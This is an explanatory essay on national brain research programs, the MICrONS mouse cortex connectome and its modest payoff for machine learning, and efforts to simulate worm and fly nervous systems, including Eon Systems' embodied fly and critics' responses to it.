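The figures through 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and the 2026 figures come from the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Almost all of the $108 million increase in 2026 came from a larger Cures Act payment that the 2016 law had already scheduled.

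The American program's yearly budgets from 2014 to 2025 add up to roughly $4.4 billion, close to the $4.5 billion that Bargmann and Newsome's group had requested. The Human Brain Project, by comparison, received about 60% of its planned billion euros. The American funding did not follow the planned schedule, however. In 2025, spending was $321 million instead of the planned $500 million.

The last Cures Act money ran out on September 30, 2026. The initiative has no end date, and NIH says it will continue for as long as Congress provides base funding. If the base stays at $234 million, the 2027 budget will be about a third of the 2023 peak. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organizations asked in the spring of 2026 for $468 million, the size of the base in 2022.

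The House Appropriations Committee's 2027 bill has no Cures Act money, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats. It would still raise NIH's total budget by $100 million, to $47.3 billion, although the president had asked for a cut of more than 10%. Congress could therefore make up the loss if it wanted to. COSSA, an association of social scientists, predicted in its *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) that the fiscal year would begin with stopgap funding. Lawmakers had not finished by November 16, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version.

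The Trump administration also removed Walter Koroshetz, one of the initiative's two leaders, from his post as head of NIH's neurology institute. The other leader is the director of the mental health institute, which has had only an acting director since June 2024. NIH now pays for more grants several years in advance, so each year's budget covers fewer projects. This contributed to a 37% fall in the number of neuroscience grants in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*. In August 2026 NIH announced a new BRAIN program for teams of three to six investigators and gave them 38 days to apply.

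The initiative still has a new plan for the next ten years. It would combine nearly 12 petabytes of data from nine archives, develop treatments aimed at particular circuits, and adapt tools used in animals for people. The fourth priority is "NeuroAI", which means using AI to understand neural circuits and using the findings to improve AI. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding* says NIH would support this with data challenges and seed grants. The neuroscientist J. Anthony Movshon doubts this support could add much to what industry already spends.

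None of the seven goals from 2014 was to improve AI. NIH has now made the spillover that worried Bostrom one of its aims, although a seed grant is tiny next to an AI company's budget.

### Japan's marmosets

Japan's Brain/MINDS program ran from 2014 to the spring of 2024 under Hideyuki Okano, with a first-year budget of about ¥3 billion ($27 million). It aimed to map the brain of the common marmoset, a small monkey, and use it to study human brain disorders.

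The marmoset was a compromise between the mouse and the macaque. Mice are cheap and easy to modify genetically, but they have little that corresponds to the human prefrontal cortex, which is important in many psychiatric illnesses. Macaques are closer to people but are large, slow to breed and hard to modify. Marmosets have a primate prefrontal cortex, live in families and call to each other constantly. They can breed at about 18 months and often have twins. Their cortex is nearly smooth, so microscopes can reach areas that are hidden in folds in a macaque. Japanese researchers had also shown in 2009 that genetically modified marmosets could pass a new gene to their offspring, the first time this had been done in a primate.

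The program delivered much of what it had planned. Its members published an atlas of gene activity in the newborn marmoset brain, MRI scans of 216 living animals, and maps of where fibers from the prefrontal cortex go. Like the Human Brain Project's atlas, those maps are too coarse to be a connectome. A team under Atsushi Miyawaki made a light-producing enzyme bright enough to reveal active neurons deep inside a moving marmoset. Other researchers bred marmosets with a mutation that causes Alzheimer's disease in people. The marmoset research has yet to lead to a new treatment, which is not surprising after ten years, much of which was spent making the animals and the maps.

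The successor, Brain/MINDS 2.0, started in 2024 and is due to last six years. It brings together animal and clinical research and includes work on a "digital brain", in which researchers will combine the data in computer models. Japan is turning to simulation after a decade of measurement, the opposite order from the Human Brain Project.

### China's body with two wings

The China Brain Project is the only one of the three that paired neuroscience with AI from the start. *China Brain Project* (2016), by Mu-ming Poo and colleagues, describes the design as "one body, two wings". The body is basic research on how the brain produces cognition. One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disorders, and the other is brain-inspired computing and AI.

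The Chinese government included its brain project in the five-year plan in 2016, but scientists argued for years over priorities, and the first national call for proposals came only in 2021. It offered about ¥3.1 billion for 59 research topics. The budget for the first five years was around ¥5 billion ($746 million), or some $150 million a year, less than half of what the BRAIN Initiative received even after its 2024 cut. Beijing and Shanghai had meanwhile opened their own brain institutes, and many Chinese laboratories draw on both city and national money, so it is hard to attribute a particular result to the national project.

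Much of the Chinese program's output resembles that of the American program. Chinese teams traced the full branches of more than 6,000 neurons from the mouse prefrontal cortex, and in 2023 they published an atlas of the macaque cortex with 264 cell types.

The most ambitious result is a human-scale simulation from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2024), by Wenlian Lu, Jianfeng Feng and colleagues, describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses that ran on 14,012 GPUs. At high firing rates, it was about 120 times slower than real time.

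The neurons are as simple as the ones on a spiking chip. MRI scans of a person determine how many neurons go in each small piece of the model and how strongly the pieces connect. The team then used data assimilation, which weather forecasters use to keep a model in line with observations. The software repeatedly compares the model's predicted blood-oxygen signal with the signal from the person's scan and adjusts the strength of the synapses to reduce the difference.

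After this, the simulated signal at rest closely matched the real one. The researchers had adjusted the model to produce this match, which makes it weaker evidence. They also tried a visual task, which is a better test but still relied on brain scans. The model has about 560 synapses per neuron, while a human neuron has thousands. Its wiring, like that of the larger CerebroSim model of 2026, is based on MRI, so at the level of individual neurons it matches a human brain in little besides their number.

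China has also built the largest neuromorphic computer by number of neurons. Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University announced in August 2025, has 960 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses, or only about 50 synapses per neuron. It has nearly twice as many neurons as Intel's Hala Point, but about a third as many as a macaque's brain. It uses about 2,000 watts, as much as an electric kettle. One of the first programs its builders ran was a language model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

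### Do China's leading AI models owe anything to the project?

There is little sign that China's best AI models draw on the China Brain Project. They come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which publish a good deal about their methods. DeepSeek's 2024 report on its V3 model describes a transformer trained by gradient descent on 2,048 Nvidia GPUs, and a hedge fund financed the company. Google introduced the transformer in 2017, four years before the China Brain Project awarded its first national grants.

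These models do resemble the brain in one way. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text, much as only a small share of the brain's neurons are active at a time. But machine-learning researchers proposed this kind of design in 1991, and companies adopted it because it reduces computation.

The clearest attempt to join the two fields is SpikingBrain, a pair of language models that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in 2025. The models turn much of their internal activity into spikes and can process very long texts quickly. But the team made the smaller one by converting one of Alibaba's ordinary Qwen models and training it further, so most of its abilities came from conventional AI. As with the DeepSeek model on Darwin Monkey, researchers in brain-inspired computing used work from the leading models but made no obvious contribution to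 them.

The project may have helped in less visible ways, for example by training students who later joined AI companies. Such an effect would be hard to detect, and any other well-funded computing program would have trained people too.

### Better steering or an easier target?

The programs that aimed to build tools and maps came closer to their targets than the one that aimed to simulate a human brain. The BRAIN Initiative produced a cell census, and Brain/MINDS produced marmoset atlases. China's work has similarly produced cell atlases and large machines, but no leading AI.

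Much of this difference comes from the choice of target. Planners can pick tools that already partly work, as single-cell gene sequencing did in 2014, and almost any progress will meet a goal like "better recordings". The parts of *BRAIN 2025* that resembled Markram's promise, the theory and the full explanation of thought, remain undone. A high success rate shows that the planners judged well what was possible, which is valuable, but not that they changed what happened.

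The case that funders steered the technology is strongest for the cell atlases. Sequencing was getting cheaper for reasons unrelated to brain research, and somebody would have used it on brains. But a common census of a whole mouse brain required many laboratories to use the same methods and share their data, which they had little reason to do unless a funder insisted. The case is weaker for Neuropixels and adaptive stimulation, which had other backers. NIH's neurology and mental health institutes together have about $5 billion a year, more than ten times the BRAIN budget, so some of the initiative's scientists would have found other grants for the same work.

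The budget cuts might eventually show whether funding matters. If it does, progress on BRAIN's tools should slow relative to progress on similar tools that companies or private foundations pay for. It is too soon to see such a slowdown, because many results published in 2026 come from grants awarded when the budget was near its peak.

China and the United States allow a rough comparison on AI. China decided in 2016 to fund brain-inspired AI as a national goal, while the United States left AI out of its main brain program until 2025. In both countries, private companies then built the leading systems from transformers and GPUs. The two cases are not independent, because ideas cross borders, and $150 million a year spread over all of neuroscience is a weak intervention. Still, if a national brain program could decide which kind of AI a country gets, the effect should have appeared in China.

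## MICrONS: mapping a cubic millimetre of cortex to improve machine learning

NIH left AI out of its plan for the BRAIN Initiative, but another federal agency joined the initiative mainly to improve AI. In January 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, invited proposals for a program called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, or MICrONS. Its aim, according to IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, was to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". Better AI was therefore the program's goal, not the side effect that people usually have in mind when they worry that brain research will speed up AI.

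### What IARPA wanted from the cortex

IARPA wanted software that could recognize things in images as well as a human analyst. At the time, image-recognition software needed hundreds of pictures of an object to learn what it looked like, while a person may need only one. David Markowitz, who later managed the program, said in BrainFacts' *Teasing Out the Mysteries of the Brain to Enhance Artificial Intelligence* that someone who has seen a Segway once will recognize the next one. Nextgov's *How Reverse-Engineering the Brain Could Help Machines Learn* (2015) reported that IARPA hoped for "human-like proficiency" at this kind of one-shot learning, at sorting unlabeled data into groups and at making sense of whole scenes.

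MICrONS researchers were to record and map a cubic millimeter of cortex, work out how the circuit learns and represents what an animal sees, and use the findings to develop new algorithms. IARPA committed $100 million and recruited three teams, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. David Cox led one at Harvard. Tai Sing Lee led another at Carnegie Mellon University, with $12 million over five years, as Byron Spice wrote for the university. The third, under Andreas Tolias at Baylor College of Medicine, wanted to discover the cortex's "algorithms and learning rules", according to *Unlocking the secrets of the brain's intelligence to develop smarter technologies* (2016). Tolias's group later made the program's main map with the Allen Institute and Princeton University.

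In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, used almost exactly this map as an example of something neuroscientists should not bother to ask for. He thought it was impossible to get the full wiring diagram of a cubic millimeter of brain and record the firing of all its neurons.

The map was difficult to make, but it was the clearer of IARPA's two goals. Everyone could agree on what it should contain, whereas nobody knew what one of the cortex's algorithms would look like or how to recognize it in a wiring diagram.

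### From a live mouse to a wiring map

The map comes from a single male mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the three institutions made it.

The Baylor researchers first recorded the mouse's neurons while it was alive. The mouse was genetically modified so that its excitatory neurons, which encourage other neurons to fire, contained a protein that glows when the cell is active. The researchers replaced a small disk of its skull with glass, held its head still under a microscope and let it run on a treadmill while it watched videos. It saw about 84 minutes of video in each of 14 sessions in March 2018, mostly ten-second clips from films, sports footage and a virtual landscape. The researchers also tracked its pupil and running speed, because both are related to activity in the visual cortex. They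 recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons in the primary visual cortex and three neighboring areas.

They then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute in Seattle. Staff there removed the tissue and cut it into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometers thick. People watched the cutting machine around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it, because losing several slices in a row could make neurons impossible to follow across the gap. Five automated electron microscopes photographed the slices over about six months, producing two petabytes of images.

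At Princeton, software lined up the images, correcting for folds and cracks in the slices. Convolutional networks, a kind of neural network designed for images, then traced each cell from slice to slice and marked the synapses. To measure the software's errors, people marked 8,611 synapses by hand in small samples of the tissue. About 96% of the synapses the software reported were real, and it found 89% of the real ones.

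The software traced dendrites very well but often lost track of axons, which can be extremely thin. Proofreaders have to find the missing pieces of an axon and cut away pieces that belong to other cells. One axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. By September 2024, people and automated tools had made more than a million corrections, yet only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons. The software had separated about 84,000 neurons in the part of the tissue where proofreading took place. At 500 corrections a week, proofreading the remaining axons by hand would take very roughly 350 to 3,500 person-years.

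The last step was to find the recorded neurons in the electron microscope images. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand, using blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks, and software matched many more with somewhat lower accuracy.

### What the map showed

The main results appeared in a group of *Nature* papers in April 2025. The map has more than 200,000 cells, including non-neuronal cells, and about 524 million synapses. Bae and colleagues call it a first draft of Crick's impossible experiment. It is a draft because many axons still need correcting and the glowing protein responds too slowly to show every spike.

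One of the papers, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025), tested the old idea that neurons which respond to similar things tend to connect to each other. The researchers started with 148 neurons whose reconstructed axons proofreaders had corrected. They compared the cells each neuron connected to with cells whose dendrites came within five micrometers of its axon without forming a synapse. The connected cells' responses to videos were more similar to the neuron's own. Earlier researchers had found this mostly in small patches of the primary visual cortex, but Ding and colleagues found it across layers and between areas, in both directions.

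They also separated what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Axons tended to run close to dendrites of cells that were similar in either respect. But once an axon and a dendrite were close, only similarity in what the cells responded to made a synapse more likely. The effects are clear in such a large sample, but some are small. The correlation between how similarly two connected neurons respond and the size of their synapse is 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size.

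The second finding was that cells receiving input from the same neuron resemble each other even more than the rule for pairs predicts.

Models like Blue Brain's, which predicted wiring only from where branches touch, could not have reproduced either rule because they contained no information about what each neuron responds to. Members of the Blue Brain team have since studied the measured wiring themselves. Many inhibitory neurons in the MICrONS map connect to particular types of cell, although researchers often treat inhibition as dampening everything nearby, as Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024) point out in *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome*.

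### What machine learning gained

IARPA's *MICrONS* reports that in mid-2019 the program showed for the first time that an algorithm informed by neuroscience could outperform the state of the art. By the end of the program, the teams had delivered image-recognition algorithms that handled noise better. That is far short of revolutionizing machine learning, and the researchers' publications suggest the achievement was even smaller.

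Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, describe how Tolias's group made such an algorithm. They showed mice 5,100 photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time. For each pair of photographs i and j, they calculated a number S between −1 and 1 that measures how similarly the mouse's neurons responded to the two. They then trained a network to classify images while also making its own responses similar for the same pairs. In other words, the training minimized

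L = L_task + α · [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

averaged over many pairs. L_task is the ordinary classification error, α sets how much the mouse matters, and the arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1.

The mouse-trained network classified about 50% of the noisiest test images correctly, compared with 20% for an ordinary network. It also resisted adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool a network, slightly better. By one standard measure, an attacker had to change the image about a third more. But engineers could already defend a network without any brain data by training it on such attacks. By the same measure, a network trained this way was more than eight times as robust as the mouse-trained one, though it did worse against other kinds of attack.

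Li and colleagues didn't know which feature of the mouse's responses made the network more robust. They hoped that identifying it would let engineers use the principle without recording any neurons. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, seem to have found much of the answer. The mouse's similarity scores closely tracked a simple comparison of the pixels in the two photographs, with a correlation of 0.83. When they replaced the mouse scores with a rounded version of the pixel comparison, the network became just as robust. It also failed against the same kind of attack that had defeated the mouse-trained version.

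Researchers might have missed this trick without the mouse data, but it is simple image processing and does not match the best specialized defenses. It also came from recordings alone, so the wiring map, the most original part of the program, contributed nothing to it.

The map's main finding does not give engineers much to copy either. Ding and colleagues used gradient descent to train a simple network of 1,000 units to classify images, and it developed both of the patterns they had seen in the mouse. Deleting connections between similar units hurt its accuracy more than deleting other connections of the same strength, so connections between similar units are probably useful, but the network had developed them without being instructed to imitate a brain.

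Meanwhile, AI researchers found another way to build systems that learn from a few examples. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model built on the transformer design, could do many new tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt, and later models can do the same with pictures. These models came from more data, more computing power and better engineering, and there is no sign that they used anything from MICrONS. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers as strikingly unlike brains, with no internal dynamics and no ability to tell time.

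### How much has AI owed to neuroscience?

One disappointing program would mean little if neuroscience had regularly produced advances in AI before. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) examines the favorite examples of the many people who think it has, convolutional networks and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards). He concludes that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that most ideas went from AI to neuroscience. A research center dedicated to connecting the two fields supported his work, so he had no obvious reason to play the connection down.

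Convolutional networks go back to experiments on cats. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in the visual cortex respond to light only in particular places. Kunihiko Fukushima designed an artificial network based on their work in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained the first practical version to read handwritten digits. Such a network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, which made it practical by greatly reducing how much it has to learn. Gershman points out that this contradicts what Hubel and Wiesel saw, since the regions of the visual field that their cells responded to varied a lot in size and shape.

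As an example from reinforcement learning, Gershman compares two publications by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, from 1981 and 1990, on how animals learn to associate events. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the later one used temporal-difference learning, the method behind many modern systems. Gershman argues that if the experiments had been enough to suggest the method, it should have appeared in 1981. Between the two publications, Sutton and Barto slowly worked out the engineering problem. The best-known research connecting the method to dopamine in the brain came only after that.

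Gershman also argues, more generally, that researchers cannot find the principles in brain data without a theory of what to look for. Neuroscientists have usually borrowed such theories from fields like engineering and physics. This objection applies directly to IARPA's plan, because on this view a more detailed map does not help much until somebody has an idea to test on it.

Others give neuroscience more credit. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) traces neuroscience's influence on machine learning back to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network from 1958. In 2023, Anthony Zador and colleagues, whom Gershman quotes, called neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI and asked for more investment. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* argues that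 engineers could still learn from brains how to make AI that is more flexible and uses less data and energy.

Gershman's two cases don't refute this. Fukushima did start from Hubel and Wiesel's findings, and a loose hint can save researchers years of searching. The idea of computing with a network of simple neurons also came from thinking about brains. But all of these hints were coarse, and none required a connectome. Neuroscientists had supplied most of them by the 1960s, using single electrodes and experiments on animal behavior. Because AI researchers have so far used only a rough outline of the brain, while an emulation needs the details, the spillover that Bostrom feared is less likely to come from wiring maps than from brain research in general.

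It is too early to rule out a later payoff. Proofreaders have corrected only a small share of the MICrONS axons, and most of the analysis is recent. The program's $100 million is also small compared with what companies spend on AI. If the map eventually leads to a useful algorithm, though, engineers will be adding it to systems that already do most of what IARPA wanted in 2015.

### How AI made brain maps cheaper

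AI was essential to MICrONS itself. Convolutional networks, a method that began with research on the visual cortex, aligned the images, traced the cells and found the synapses. The researchers also built a "digital twin" of the mouse, a large AI model that predicts how the mouse's recorded neurons would respond to new videos. Ding and colleagues used the twin to compare how neurons would respond to 250 new clips, because the mouse had watched only six clips often enough for a direct comparison. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes how the model also helps predict the structure of the neurons from their activity. Stanford plans to use the same general approach in its human brain project of 2026.

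Plans to map a whole mouse brain show most clearly how AI affects costs. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. At least 96% of the money would therefore go to correcting the software's mistakes.

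In 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tool designed to reduce this cost. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, to teach it how real neurons curve and branch. When the software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how plausible the result looks and rejects implausible joins. According to Schons, this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If the same saving held for an entire mouse brain, Wellcome's $7–21 billion would fall to about $90–260 million, roughly the cost of the imaging. It might not hold, since a whole brain contains many regions and much longer axons than the samples researchers have worked with so far.

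Expansion microscopy could make the imaging cheaper too. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in diapers and let it swell to as much as 20 times its original width. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details less than about 200 nanometers apart, but after a 20-fold expansion, that distance corresponds to 10 nanometers in the original tissue, about the size of a pixel in an electron microscope map. Light microscopes can also capture color. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organization, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which show up as different colors and make it easier for software to tell neighboring cells apart.

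Schons thinks these advances could make a mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he says the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Either figure is a small fraction of the 2023 estimate. Both are forecasts from someone who wants emulation to succeed, and they assume that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading. Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to reduce the risks of AI, but he is now less sure it would help because AI is moving so fast.

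### Two complete flies and a small piece of mouse

So far, the tools have been most successful on flies. In 2024, FlyWire completed and publicly released the first wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons (Rivera, 2024, *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome*). FlyWire used existing electron microscope images and, according to Bae and colleagues, tracing and proofreading tools developed for MICrONS. This may be MICrONS's most important effect outside its own data. Fly neurons are much easier to proofread than mouse neurons, taking 20 to 30 minutes each rather than 40 hours or more, according to Schons.

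Two years later, on September 3, 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly, made with the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and other partners, and called it the largest brain map to date. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as a seamless map of the brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, in a single animal. Because the map includes the nerve cord, researchers can follow signals out of the brain toward the circuits that move the body, which matters to those trying to run fly maps as simulations.

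A fly map is also more useful than a mouse map of the same quality. Many of a fly's cell types consist of a few neurons that do much the same job in every fly, so scientists can usually apply a map of one fly to another. In a mouse, one type may include a huge number of cells that respond to different things. A map of one mouse's cortex is therefore a much poorer guide to the details of another's, and researchers need recordings from the same animal to interpret the map.

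Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet. Bae and colleagues noted in 2025 that no electron microscope dataset covered even one whole area of a mammal's brain. IARPA puts the MICrONS volume at 100,000 neurons, about one in 700 of those in a mouse. NIH now pays for further proofreading of this map and lets outside scientists request corrections to the cells they want to study. In 2023 it also started BRAIN CONNECTS, a larger program that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to develop the means to map the rest by 2033. The BRAIN Initiative's budget has fallen by more than a third since then, so meeting the 2033 goal depends on funding from Congress as well as on the software.

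IARPA paid for a brain map to improve AI, but neuroscientists got most of the benefit. Progress in AI, which had happened largely without them, then made the next maps affordable. This order is awkward for anyone who hopes to bring emulation forward ahead of AI, because proofreading is the largest cost of a mammalian connectome, and the best way to reduce it is to wait for better AI or help build it. Tracing neurons requires AI far short of human-level intelligence, so a mouse map could in principle have come before human-level AI. In practice, the companies and laboratories that improved image recognition had other reasons to do so, and they went on to develop AI beyond it.

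## Simulating whole worms and flies, from OpenWorm to Eon Systems

A few groups much smaller than the BRAIN Initiative and MICrONS have set out to copy a whole nervous system, which neither of those projects aimed to do. They began with the simplest animals available. Their budgets were far smaller than the Human Brain Project's, but they also had fewer institutions to satisfy. Their results should show whether a clear goal can make up for a small budget.

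### The worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimeter long with 302 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986. Schons estimates that it cost about $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in total. Scientists have been trying to simulate the worm for more than 25 years, according to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*.

The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011 and aimed to build the first detailed biophysical simulation of the worm. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, describe the simulation's two main parts. One program calculates the electrical activity of the neurons and muscles, and another calculates how the muscles bend the worm's body in a fluid or gel. Contributors can then compare the result with videos of real worms.

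In 2018, though, the developers still set the neurons' activity by hand. Signals traveled from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the simulated worm could not sense what it touched. Its wriggling tested the simulated muscles and fluid, but biologists could learn little from it about how a worm's nervous system produces movement. Many of the numbers the developers needed were missing because electrical recordings existed for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels. The team planned to fill the gaps with data on related channels from other species.

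In December 2024, a Chinese team led by Lei Ma linked a simulated worm's body and nervous system in both directions, using a model called BAAIWorm. Its neurons have several compartments each, like Blue Brain's, and drive 96 muscles. As the simulated worm moves, it senses changes in food concentration, which affect its neurons' subsequent activity. The team adjusted the connection strengths until the model's electrical behavior matched measurements from real worms. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the model's senses are still simplified. BAAIWorm moves much like a real worm, but neither it nor OpenWorm is a copy of a particular worm, and unlike real worms, neither learns from experience.

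### What a wiring map leaves out

Modelers who work from a connectome usually assume that more synapses make a stronger connection, but the strength also depends on where the synapses sit on the receiving cell and how that cell processes the signal. Most of the worm's neurons respond with graded changes in voltage rather than spikes, and a map of their shapes doesn't show how each one will respond.

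The map also doesn't directly show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell. That depends on the chemical the synapse releases and the receiving cell's receptors. For flies, software can predict the chemical from electron microscope images, though it makes mistakes.

Neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing molecules called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, point out that this may be one reason the worm's wiring poorly predicts how activity spreads through its nervous system. The wiring map does not include the rules of plasticity either.

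Recording the living worm could supply much of this, but it is hard to do. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm held still, and less than a third in one that can crawl. Schons explains that a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and twists into shapes that no current software can track. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* adds that the existing data on molecules, wiring and activity come from different worms, which makes them hard to combine.

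Critics of emulation often cite the worm as proof that it is hopeless. Schons fairly replies that the smallest nervous system is not the easiest to measure. But a shortage of computing power can't explain why nobody has emulated the worm's 302 neurons, because a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

### A fly brain made of identical neurons

Shiu and colleagues tried a bolder approach on a much larger brain. They took about 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map, gave all of them the same electrical properties and used the wiring to set everything else. Each neuron follows two equations:

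τₘ · dv/dt = (v₀ − v) + g

τₛ · dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from its synapses. The input fades with a time constant τₛ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage leaks back toward rest with a time constant τₘ of 20 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, or falls by the same amount if the upstream neuron is inhibitory. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and resets. With these numbers, about 160 excitatory synapses have to receive a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

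The team tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire every time. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations.

They then made predictions about 106 types of neuron and checked them in real flies, modified so that light would switch on one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but always predicting "no" would have been right for 92, or 87%. The ten hits out of 11 are more impressive, because 11 random guesses would have found only one or two.

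The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions the team could check, or 84% without this screen. One correct prediction was surprising because biologists had thought that a certain group of taste neurons attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so an inhibitory neuron that acts alone has nothing to inhibit. This is probably why the model missed a cell type that makes real flies extend the proboscis, apparently by silencing another inhibitory cell. It also missed a type that seems to rely on neuropeptides. These gaps are serious for an emulation, but the model is right often enough to be very useful already to a biologist deciding which of 127,400 neurons to study next.

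### Eon's fly in a virtual body

Philip Shiu, who led that research at Berkeley, is now head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains. In March 2026 its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. The Decoder covered the claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. According to the announcement in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, the underlying brain model predicts "motor behavior" with 95% accuracy. That matches the score from the test of 106 cell types, where the only behavior was lifting the proboscis and most of the correct answers were "no".

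A few days later, Eon Systems published a much more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had joined Shiu's brain model to existing models of the fly's visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software translates events such as a taste of sugar into activity in the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and moves the simulated body accordingly. For example, two pairs of these neurons control turning, and another type controls forward speed. A real fly has about 1,300 descending neurons, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*.

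The descending neurons adjust controllers that researchers had already trained to imitate the walking of real flies, rather than moving the legs directly. Eon Systems aptly compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The smooth walking in the video comes from the controllers, which are not part of the emulated brain.

The engineers also set by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects the body. The visual neurons are active but have little influence on what the fly does, so the company calls them somewhat "decorative." Learning, hunger, hormones and other internal states are largely missing, so the fly reacts to sugar the same way however much it has eaten. The company warns against taking the demonstration as proof that wiring alone is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behavior.

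Outside scientists were harsher. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network connected to this body in the same way might produce a walking fly. He said Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model was better than that. Shiu partly agreed, saying the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggesting it be called a digital twin or an embodied model.

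The fly also does not meet the definition of emulation in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a survey of the field that Shiu had co-written (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The survey requires even a minimal emulation to represent the differences between types of neuron, but in Shiu's model, neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit.

### A worm brain that makes a fly walk

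Bingni Brunton of the University of Washington had been preparing an experiment to make Turaga's point and rushed to finish it after Eon's video came out. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's nervous system to a fly's body.

The fly's body has 148 simulated sensors that measure the positions and movements of its legs and trunk. The team fed the sensors' signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations, without regard to what those neurons do in a worm. Activity then spread through the worm's connectome to its motor neurons. The team placed an artificial neural network between the motor neurons and the fly's six legs and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies. The connectome did not change during training.

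The resulting walk was very realistic. Worms have no legs, and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than a worm has neurons, so the worm's wiring cannot contain instructions for walking like a fly. All the learning took place in the added network. The worm's neurons only had to supply a varied signal that kept time with the legs, and Brunton and colleagues expect that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well.

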